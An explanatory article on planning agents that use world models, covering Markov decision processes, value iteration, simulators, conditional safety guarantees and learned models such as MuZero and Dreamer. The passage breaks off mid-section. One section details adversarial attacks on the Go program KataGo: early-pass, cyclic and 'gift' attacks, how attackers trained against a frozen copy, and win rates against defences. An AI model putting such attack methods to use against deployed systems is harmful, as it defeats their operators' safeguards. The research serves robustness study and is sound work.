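# Planning with a given world model, and what it means for safety claims about planning agents

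## What does it mean for a planning agent to be given a world model?

A planning agent chooses its actions by predicting what each would lead to. It makes these predictions using a world model, a description of how situations change when the agent acts. Chess programs work this way, and so do the control systems of some mobile robots and underwater vehicles.

The theory of planning agents grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and much of it assumes that the agent already has a correct model. Safety claims about these agents often make the same assumption. An engineer uses the model to compute how likely an accident is. Even if the computation is flawless, whether the result holds for the machine depends on how well the model matches the true environment, the process in which the machine acts. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, that even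 when predictions are good, errors in observation, memory, execution or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of a world model is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, and not on how the agent got there. Take a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build the process from five components:

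- S, the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment. For the robot it could be the position in the building and whether there is a parcel on board, with one extra state for a robot that has fallen down the stairs.
- A, the set of actions, such as moving one step east or putting the parcel down.
- P, the transition function. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. In a small grid example from Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, a robot that tries to move east gets there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.
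- r, the reward. r(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The delivery robot might receive 1 for handing over a parcel and 0 for everything else.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a late delivery counts for less than an early one.

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It may also give probabilities for several actions. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π from then on:

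V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Since no reward exceeds 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon because it shows how far ahead consequences still matter. Other problems have a fixed number of steps and add up the rewards without a discount.

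The average in the formula depends on the transition function P, so a policy has a value only under a particular P. The same policy can do very well under one transition function and disastrously under another.

### What a planner does with a model

A planner that has P and r can work out the best policy before the agent has moved at all. The classic procedure is value iteration. It starts from an arbitrary guess Q(s, a) of what it is worth, in the long run, to take action a in state s. It then replaces every guess with the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best guesses one step later:

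new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error, measured as distance from the best values in the model, by γ or less. With γ = 0.99 and a first guess of zero everywhere, the error is at most 100 at the start, and 691 passes are enough to push it below 0.1. Further passes add no information about the building. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q in whatever state it is in.

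When a problem has too many states for a full table, a planner can search forward from the current state. It applies the model repeatedly to produce rollouts, which are sequences of predicted states, picks the action whose rollouts turn out best, and searches again after the next step. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) call the result a local solution in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, because it covers only some states and the planner usually discards it afterwards.

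According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), finding the best policy for a known model is "a purely computational problem, not a statistical problem". Reinforcement learning usually deals with the statistical problem, because the agent does not know the model and has to learn from data how to act.

Model-based methods first estimate P and then plan with the estimate. In a small problem, the robot can estimate its chance of moving east from a given spot as the fraction of past attempts that succeeded. Model-free methods skip that stage and learn values or a policy directly from experience. Q-learning, for example, adjusts its Q table after each observed step. A model-free robot could learn that the edge of a staircase is a bad place to be without representing the probability of a fall.

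Model-free methods need less memory, but a model can be reused for new tasks. For example, a robot with a good model of a building can plan a route to an office it has never delivered to. Chen and colleagues also find that model-based methods can work with the smallest possible amount of data in all three data-collection settings they study, while standard Q-learning needs more in some cases.

A world model also affects which safety claims can be verified. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper in favour of AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, points out that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, one could verify that a robot's wheels stop when its sensor detects an edge. Proving that the robot rarely falls requires a model of the world, even if the robot itself uses none,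 because falling is an outcome in the world.

### Three senses of "given"

A given model is one that the planner, or the proof, takes as correct and does not revise. People use the phrase for three different situations.

A chess program that implements the rules correctly has an exact model of the game, because the rules define which position follows from each move. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero plans with such rules, and Moerland and colleagues use it as their example of learning with a known model.

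Engineers can also supply the model by writing equations for the motors and the floor or by building a simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, where the surroundings are known or controllable. They expect a model's assumptions, and the point where it stops applying, to be clearest when the model is built by hand. But they concede that building models by hand may never produce an accurate enough model of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem.

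Unlike the rules of chess, a simulator describes something other than itself, so it can be wrong. Even a model of something people designed in full detail can be wrong. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) notes that proofs about computer chips assume that the analog circuits work, that the chip stays within its design limits, and that there is not too much electromagnetic radiation nearby. The book concludes that no model captures the whole of a particular chip.

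In the third sense, a world model is given by mathematical assumption. A theorem about planning may start by assuming that P and r are known. Chen and colleagues introduce value iteration this way, "assuming access to exact model specification". Nobody has to build or measure anything to make this assumption, and it is harmless within the mathematics. The theorem then holds for any transition function, including one that resembles no real environment.

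The three senses are easy to confuse because the algorithm and the symbols are the same in each. An engineer can apply a theorem that assumes a correct model to a simulator, and then place a confidence in the result that would be justified only if the model were exact, as the rules of chess are. The field's terminology adds to the confusion. Moerland and colleagues put known and given models in one category and remark that methods of this kind can ignore model uncertainty. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* even uses the phrase "known (e.g., learned) model", so that "known" covers a model estimated from data. The distinction doesn't matter for computing a policy, but it matters a great deal for a claim about accidents, because the three senses offer very different grounds for believing the numbers.

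### Forms of access

Models also differ in what a planner can do with them. An explicit model, which gives P as a table or a formula, allows the most. A computer can use it to calculate the chance of a fall directly, and an engineer can look up a single entry and dispute it.

More often the planner has only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns one randomly drawn next state. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, distinguish three ways of using one. With random access, which other authors call a generative model, the planner can start from any state. With local access, it can return only to initial states and states the simulator has already produced. With online access, it can only go back to the start or continue from its current state.

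Random access is often hard for a simulator to provide. Yin and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that moves objects. If a planner chooses arbitrary positions and speeds, it will often describe a physically impossible scene, with one object inside another. Local access avoids this problem because it only requires the simulator to be able to save its state and load it again.

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) explains that stronger forms of access can simulate weaker ones. A generative model can serve as a local simulator, and a local simulator can be used for ordinary online learning. Weaker access can require more data. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that, in some settings, a modest amount of data is enough to learn with random access but not with online access.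 Similarly, explicit probabilities can be used to generate as many samples as needed, but an agent given only samples has to estimate the probabilities. If a simulated robot falls on 1% of its trips, 10,000 simulated trips will produce about 100 falls, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

The real world gives an agent the poorest access to its dynamics. Moerland and colleagues define a model as "reversible access to the MDP dynamics (known or learned)", where MDP stands for Markov decision process. With such a model, a planner can try an action, go back and try another, whereas an agent in the real world has to continue from wherever its last action left it. Online access, as theorists define it, is less restrictive because the learner returns to the start after every episode. A robot that falls down a staircase is not reset in this way, and 10,000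 real trips at a fall rate of 1% would mean about 100 real falls.

That is a strong reason for planning in a model. But a simulator can be reset whether or not it is accurate, and every sample drawn from it is evidence about the simulator rather than the environment it models.

### The form of a safety claim

A policy can have a high value and still be unsafe, because value is an average and many quick deliveries can outweigh an occasional fall. A safety claim therefore needs a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable or how probable they are allowed to be.

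Probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science, has a compact notation for this. In the logic that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, a limit of 2% on falls within 10 steps looks like this:

M ⊨ P≤0.02 [ F≤10 fall ]

M is the model, ⊨ means "satisfies", and F means "eventually", here with a limit of 10 steps. The whole line means that in model M, the probability of reaching a state labeled "fall" within 10 steps is at most 0.02. Verification checks whether this holds for every policy the model allows. Synthesis looks for a single policy under which it holds, which is closer to what a planner does.

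Engineers use claims of this form. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes how engineers use a program called PRISM to calculate the probability of reaching states labelled "unsafe", then compare the result with the bound they require. For safety-critical systems, the bounds can come from safety integrity levels, which technical standards use to specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) also describes robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeats calculations on a Markov decision process as the map of the surroundings changes.

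In ordinary language, the claim about a planner is a conditional guarantee:

If the true environment behaves like model M, then the probability of harm under policy π is at most d.

A proof of this sentence shows that its second half follows from its first. It gives no reason to believe the first half, which is a factual claim and needs measurement. *A Holistic Approach in Embedded System Development* (2015) makes the same point about model checking in general, which verifies a model of the system and is only as good as that model.

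Careful authors state that their guarantees depend on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee as holding "with respect to the world model", and they separately require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses different symbols for two easily confused probabilities. One can derive the probability of harm under a theory τ from that theory, but people want to know the probability under the true theory, τ*.

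### The delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot can reach an office by two routes. The short one takes 10 steps and runs beside an open stairwell. The other is longer but safe. The building's owner accepts at most a 2% chance of a fall per trip, and the planner picks the quickest route that meets this limit.

In the robot's model, each step beside the stairwell carries a 0.001 chance of a fall. The short route has ten such steps, so the predicted risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0%. That is within the limit, so the planner chooses the short route. But the true chance of a fall is 0.01 per step, so the actual risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

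| | In the model | In the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall per step | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a fall per trip | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Expected falls in 1,000 trips | about 10 | about 96 |
| Within the 2% limit? | yes | no |

The proof about the model was correct. The planner made no arithmetic errors, and in a building that behaved like the model, a fall would occur on only 1.0% of trips. But the claim about the world, that this robot stays within 2% in this building, was false.

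The claim would still have held if the true chance of a fall had been as high as about 0.002 per step, twice the figure in the model. The true chance was 0.01, ten times the model's figure. Yet the model looks good by the usual standards of prediction, because its probability of a fall is off by only 0.009 at each step and a forecast of "no fall on this step" is right 99 times out of 100. The error also changed the robot's route. With the correct figure, the planner would have calculated a 9.6% chance of a fall on the short route and sent the robot the long way round.

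## What does an exact model give a planner, and what can still go wrong?

An exact model would have kept the delivery robot off the dangerous route. If the problem is small enough, it also lets the planner compute the best policy to any desired accuracy. But an exact model does not make the robot safe, because a planner depends on more than its model.

### Value iteration step by step

Value iteration goes back to work Richard Bellman published in 1957. *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020) calls it a very basic planning method. Its update uses the highest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ as the estimated value of the next state, V(s′), so the planner can store one number per state instead of one for each action in that state.

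A sweep is one pass through all the states. Suppose the delivery robot is one step west of an office. Each attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.6, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Arriving earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and γ is 0.9. If V starts at 0, the first sweep gives 0.6, the chance of arriving at once. The second sweep adds the discounted chance of failing once and then succeeding, which gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.816. The third gives 0.894. The values approach 0.9375, the only value that the update leaves unchanged.

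Every sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. To see why, suppose every V(s′) is within e of the best value in the model. The update uses the model's own rewards and probabilities, so the only error comes from V(s′). An average of numbers that are each off by at most e is also off by at most e, and multiplying by γ reduces this to γe. Taking the maximum doesn't increase the error, because if two lists differ by at most γe in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most γe.

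After k sweeps, the error is therefore at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, 50 sweeps leave at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the initial error, but with γ = 0.99 they can leave 60%. In the example, the error shrinks faster, to 0.36 times its previous size with each sweep, because the trip ends 60% of the time and the old guess matters only in the other 40%.

A planner with an exact model doesn't need to explore. A robot that learns without a model has to try dangerous actions, or similar ones, to find out that they are dangerous. Value iteration instead uses the chance of a fall given by the transition probabilities P, even for actions the robot never takes.

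### When there are too many states to sweep

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states (cited in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), so no computer can go through them all even once.

In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed that a planner doesn't need to compute a value for every state. Their method, sparse sampling, uses a simulator that can start from any state. From the current state, the planner tries each action and samples a few next states for each. It repeats this from every sampled state, down to a fixed depth, and then works backwards as value iteration does, but averages over the samples instead of using exact probabilities.

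With A actions, C samples per action and a depth of H steps, the deepest level of this tree holds (A × C)ᴴ sampled states. This formula doesn't depend on the number of states in the environment, so for a given accuracy and discount factor, planning in a building with a million rooms need not take more computation than planning in one with ten. But the computation grows exponentially with depth. With 4 actions and 10 samples each, the deepest level holds 64,000 states at a depth of 3 and about 10¹⁶ at a depth of 10. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that no planner can avoid exponential growth if it has only a simulator and has to do well in every possible environment.

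This result shows why theorists like to assume that the agent has an exact model. An agent that learns and plans at the same time can fail because it has too little data or because it has computed too little, and you can't tell which from its score alone. If the agent has a correct simulator, the only difficulty left is choosing actions, which theorists can then measure separately. More data wouldn't reduce the computation needed to plan over a long horizon.

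### Tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

Sparse sampling puts the same effort into every action, including hopeless ones. Monte Carlo tree search instead concentrates on promising moves. AlphaZero used it with the exact rules of chess, shogi and Go, and guided the search with a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning from a position (the value).

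The search builds a tree one position at a time. Each time, it starts from the current position and walks down the tree, preferring moves that have done well so far or that the policy output rates highly, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and uses the network to estimate its value. It then includes that estimate in the average for each move on the path. After a set number of these walks, or visits, the program plays a move that the search has visited often.

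AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training pushed the policy output towards the moves the search had favoured, and the value output towards the results of the games. According to *Week 5*, lecture notes from Mohammad Hossein Rohban's course on deep reinforcement learning, the main challenge with a perfect model is to search efficiently and learn from the results.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, searches using the exact rules of the game, so every position in its tree is one that the moves would really produce. KataGo, an open-source Go program of the same type, has the same guarantee. AlphaZero's 2019 successor, MuZero, lacks this guarantee because it kept the tree search but replaced the rules inside it with a learned network, which predicts rewards, values and likely moves without having to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at its board games and also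 learned Atari video games, where DeepMind gave it no rules to search with.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo plays ordinary games far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained other programs to beat it. These attackers could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, an attacker could also query a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position, but it could not see the network's weights. It trained by playing against this copy instead of itself, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

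The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then prohibited such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. So they trained again and got a different attack, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones and the attacker captures the whole ring.

This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games, with an uncertainty of about 12 percentage points either way because the sample is small. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker is a poor Go player in general and loses to human amateurs.

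KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a lost game, often until one move before the capture. Its search used the correct rules throughout. But a search that stops before the end of the game has to rely on the network's value estimates for the positions where it stops, and here those estimates were badly wrong. The attacker's win rate fell as the number of search visits rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves robustness but will not produce a fully robust program on its own.

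KataGo has to predict its opponent's moves because it can't search every reply to the end of the game. The rules determine which position follows a move, but not which move the opponent will choose, so KataGo predicts that with its own policy network. Those predictions will often be wrong against an attacker that plays nothing like KataGo. One could object that this makes KataGo's model inexact, but a search that did cover every reply would need only the rules.

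KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by including positions from the cyclic attack in its training from December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that used even modest search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. One of the others was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer.

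| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same defender | Cyclic, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
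| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same research, reports that the first attacker in the table won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, down from 65%. Still, none of the defences stopped an opponent that could train against the finished system. The vision transformer result is also evidence against the idea that convolutional networks alone caused the vulnerability.

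The "gift" attack shows most clearly how little the exact rules helped. Go's superko rule forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule then forbids it from recapturing. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

These experiments depend on an opponent that looks for mistakes, and most environments, such as the corridors a delivery robot travels, don't contain one. But the attackers found errors that already existed in KataGo's value estimates. The errors were in positions that ordinary games seldom reach, so KataGo's excellent results in those games hadn't revealed them.

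### Perfect dynamics and a limited budget

In the Go experiments, the network misjudged positions that the search had reached. A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a search failure and cites an experiment that isolates it.

The planner in that experiment, from *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026), works from camera images in simulated tasks. It draws 300 random action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to an image of the goal. It then draws 300 new sequences around the average of those 30. After 30 rounds, or 9,000 predictions in total, it acts on the final average.

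The researchers replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, giving the planner the true dynamics. They kept everything else the same, including the number of predictions and the way of measuring distance to the goal. They ran 600 episodes each of Two-Room, where the agent has to pass through a doorway into the next room, and OGBench-Cube, where it has to push a block to a target.

| Planner | Two-Room | OGBench-Cube |
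|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| True dynamics | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| Learned model, search started from a similar demonstration | 98.2% | 88.3% |

Planning with the true dynamics helped in one task but not in the other. Gao and colleagues also checked the candidate plans at two points in each episode. In 86 of the 87 failures in Two-Room, and in 127 of the 139 in OGBench-Cube, neither check found a candidate that would have reached the goal. When a candidate would have reached the goal, the planner almost always ranked it first. Giving the search a better starting point, taken from a recorded demonstration, helped more than giving it the true dynamics.

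The experiment covers two tasks, one budget and one measure of distance, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that larger budgets would fail too. They do prove a bound for the worst case. Suppose a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, and it succeeds only if it lies within a distance ε of one hidden target. Every unsuccessful attempt gets the same feedback, so the planner learns nothing about the direction of the target. After n attempts and a final choice, its chance of success, averaged over all possible targets, is at most

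(n + 1) × c × εᵐ

where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. With 9,000 attempts, ten numbers and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 2 in a million. With only two numbers, the formula gives more than 1 and rules nothing out. Real planning problems usually give some hint of whether a plan is getting closer, so they tend to be easier than this. But the bound does not depend on the quality of the model, and a better model would not raise it.

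Checking safety by simulation has the same weakness. On the short route, the delivery robot's true risk of a fall is 9.6% per trip. If its planner ran 20 trips in an exact simulator, there would still be a 13% chance (0.904²⁰) that none included a fall.

### The wrong reward and the wrong starting point

Even with unlimited search, a planner needs two inputs that the transition function doesn't supply. One is the reward. Suppose the robot's model has the correct risk of 0.01 per step beside the stairwell, but the owner has left out the 2% limit and specified only a reward of 1 for a delivery. With γ = 0.99, a delivery on the 10th step is worth 0.91, and the robot gets that far 90.4% of the time, so the short route has a value of 0.83. If the long route takes 30 steps, its value is 0.75. The planner therefore chooses the short route, even though it correctly predicts a 9.6% chance of a fall.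 A penalty of 1 for falling would reverse the choice.

The planner also has to know which state it is in to use the transition function. If the robot is walking along the edge of the stairwell but its position sensor places it one corridor away, the planner looks up the risk for that corridor and finds none. The planner misses the danger even though every entry in the model is correct.

Planners that work from images face a version of this problem because they first compress each image into a short internal description. Gao and colleagues point out that if training forces this description to keep only what is needed to predict the next one, it can lose a feature that distinguishes the goal from a decoy. The training method they used does not by itself force this loss. If the feature is lost, the planner can't tell the goal from the decoy, however accurate its dynamics model is and however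 long it searches.

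## When is an imperfect model treated as if it were exact?

AlphaZero's tree search uses the rules of chess to determine the legal moves, the position that follows each move and the result of a finished game. MuZero replaces those rules with a learned network inside its search, but searches in much the same way. Value iteration also runs identically whether its model was copied from a rulebook or estimated from a week of robot logs. These standard methods have no input for how much to trust each of the model's predictions.

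For the planner, a learned model becomes a given model once training stops. The robot may later observe things that contradict the model, but the model's predictions stay the same until someone retrains it.

A frozen model can also affect an agent that never plans with it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* describes methods that use a model's rollouts to train a policy. The finished policy may run without the model, but it can keep biases from the rollouts. Engineers also use models to test and rank policies, and errors in the model then make the test results wrong.

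### Engineers' simulators

Robotics engineers write simulators from equations of motion and measured quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in the simulator and how the real machine behaves.

A single wrong number in the simulator can make an unsafe policy appear safe. A robot that locks its wheels slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and the simulator sets μ to 0.6. The simulated robot slides 19 centimetres, so a policy that brakes 30 centimetres from the top stair appears safe in simulation. If μ is 0.2 on the real floor, the robot slides 57 centimetres and goes over the edge. A million simulated trips would not reveal the problem, because all of them would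 use 0.6.

Engineers often vary such quantities at random during training, so that the policy has to work on a range of floors. This helps if the true friction lies within the range, but not with something the simulator leaves out, such as a loose mat on the landing.

*Towards Safe World Models* contrasts physics simulators, which may come with explicit assumptions about when they are valid, with learned simulators, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise. An engineer can find the line in a physics simulator that sets the friction coefficient to 0.6 and check it by measuring the floor's friction, but a neural network trained on video of the robot has no such line.

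### Dreamer and other latent models

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn to act inside a learned model. The model compresses each camera image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predicts how the latent state and the reward change after each action. Two further networks then learn from rollouts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target that the critic learns to match:

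V(t) = r̂(t) + γ × [ (1 − λ) × v(z(t+1)) + λ × V(t+1) ]

Here r̂(t) is the predicted reward at step t, v(z(t+1)) is the critic's estimate for the next latent state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that balances this estimate against the rest of the rollout. Every quantity on the right comes from the model or the critic. The real environment affects these quantities only through the model's training data.

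Some agents alternate between collecting experience, updating their world model and improving their policy, so they often visit the places where the model is wrong, and the next update can correct the error. DreamerV3 learns this way. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data, and every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps of play.

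Dreamer 4 did not use this correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model on a fixed set of Minecraft recordings, then froze its main network and improved the policy entirely on the model's rollouts. The agent was the first to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without any practice in the game. One motive was safety, since letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world can be dangerous.

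A frozen model can therefore be good enough for a long and difficult task. But Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* that a strong agent can contain a poor model. They trained five agents, including DreamerV3, on the video game Pong, in which a player returns a ball with a paddle. They then froze each agent's final model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the agent's own learning method, and tested that policy in the real game. Scores range from −21, the worst, to 21.

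| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each score is an average over 20 games, and each agent comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could change if the experiment were repeated. The researchers also extended the comparison from Pong to 26 Atari games for four of the agents, and the new policies did worse in at least 22.

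The frozen models produced games that looked consistent when the agent's own policy chose the actions, but when an outside policy chose them, the ball vanished or reversed direction in mid-air. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model may mainly give the agent extra practice close to what it already does, while new data keeps correcting the model's errors. They tested this by freezing models partway through training while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER less clearly so, and Simulus did not, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gap.

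Dreamer 4's success is compatible with these results. Its policy starts by imitating the recorded players, its rollouts begin from recorded situations, and its training penalises departing from the imitated behaviour. The new Pong policies weren't tied to recorded play in this way. Such ties make a policy more likely to stay where the model has data, although a Minecraft score doesn't measure how accurate the model is elsewhere.

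Developers are also trying to connect the model and the policy more closely. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) presents DWELL, a method in which an agent that processes images and text acts and learns on the same latent states it predicts. The paper notes that developers can reuse the output of a separately trained simulator, but the simulator can't take in evidence that appears while the policy is changing.

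### MuZero and value equivalence

During training, MuZero runs its model forward for a few steps alongside a recorded game and corrects its predictions of the reward, value and policy. The training objective does not compare the predicted state with the real one.

The theory behind this is value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the true environment. If this holds for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in a given state, then planning in the model is guaranteed to find the best policy for the true environment.

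He, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, checked how close MuZero comes to this. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on the landing game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real game gave.

The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect over a few steps but got steadily worse over longer horizons, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of 4 actions, or 8 in Cart Pole. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later.

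To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran MuZero's search without its policy and value networks. Without the policy network's suggestions, the search began with no preference among actions, and random rollouts in the learned model replaced the value network's estimates. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. Restoring the policy network's suggestions helped, partly because they kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

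The study covers one algorithm and three fairly simple, deterministic games, but its result raises a concern for safety checks. An engineer who uses the model to predict what would happen if the robot did something unusual, such as an emergency stop on the landing, is relying on it where it has the least data.

Even a perfectly value-equivalent model can leave out a hazard. Suppose the delivery robot again earns a reward only for deliveries. It earns nothing more on a trip if it falls down the stairs or its battery goes flat. Both outcomes have a value of 0, so the model can store them as a single state. A route with a 5% risk of a fall would then have the same value as an equally quick route with a 5% risk of a flat battery. If the robot runs over someone's foot and still delivers on time, the model doesn't need to represent the accident.

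This model would predict the value of every policy correctly, but nobody could use it to check a 2% limit on falls, because it has no state labelled "fall". As *Towards Safe World Models* points out more generally, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a model can leave things out because it only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. This becomes a problem when someone uses a model trained to predict reward to estimate harm. Developers can also train the model to predict a safety cost, which makes it keep whatever affects that cost, but this protects only against hazards that somebody thought to record.

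*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) places Dreamer in the same family as MuZero and describes that family as discarding anything that doesn't affect the best achievable value. The description fits MuZero better than Dreamer. When DreamerV3's developers switched off different training signals, they found that it relied mostly on reconstructing its observations. Training a model to reconstruct what it observes encourages it to keep information about a visible hazard, even if the hazard never affects the reward.

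Small hazards can still disappear, because a few pixels add little to the total error of an image. Lu and colleagues suspected this was happening to the ball in Pong, so they trained new models with an extra penalty for errors in the ball's pixels, which required them to specify which object mattered. For four of the five types of model, policies trained inside the new models scored 6 to 12 points higher on average in the real game.

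### Models written as code or text

A language model can also supply the world model. In one approach, the developer gives it a description of the environment and some recorded transitions, and it writes a program that computes the next state from a state and an action. The developer tests the program on the recordings, sends any mismatches back for correction, and then uses the program with an ordinary planner.

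Code of this kind is a guess, which is easy to forget because it looks like the rules of chess. Suppose it reproduces all 1,000 recorded transitions. If some rule of the environment applies once in every 1,000 transitions on average, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the recordings contain no instance of it, so the program could ignore that rule and still pass every test. But an engineer can read the code, unlike a neural network, and notice that no line refers to the stairwell.

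In another approach, the language model acts as the simulator and describes the next state in words. Developers have built simulators of websites that let browser agents practise without using the real sites. The predictions can be fluent but inconsistent with each other.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of consistency with a seating puzzle for three people and three seats. If Ann is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2, Cal must be in seat 3. The same arrangement follows if Ben is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3, so any further statement should be acceptable after both descriptions or after neither.

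GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it treated pairs of equivalent descriptions alike only 21% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 98% of those puzzles and treated equivalent descriptions alike 25% of the time. These models are old, and current ones may do much better. But no one could have detected the inconsistency from the puzzle scores alone. A planner that used such a model as its simulator could predict two different futures for the same situation, depending on the steps that led to it.

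### Four kinds of mismatch

A model can have the right states and the wrong probabilities. Suppose the robot's logs cover 100 steps beside the stairwell, where the true chance of a fall is 0.01 per step. There is a 37% chance that the logs contain no falls, and simple counting would then put the risk at zero. More data of the same kind would correct the estimate.

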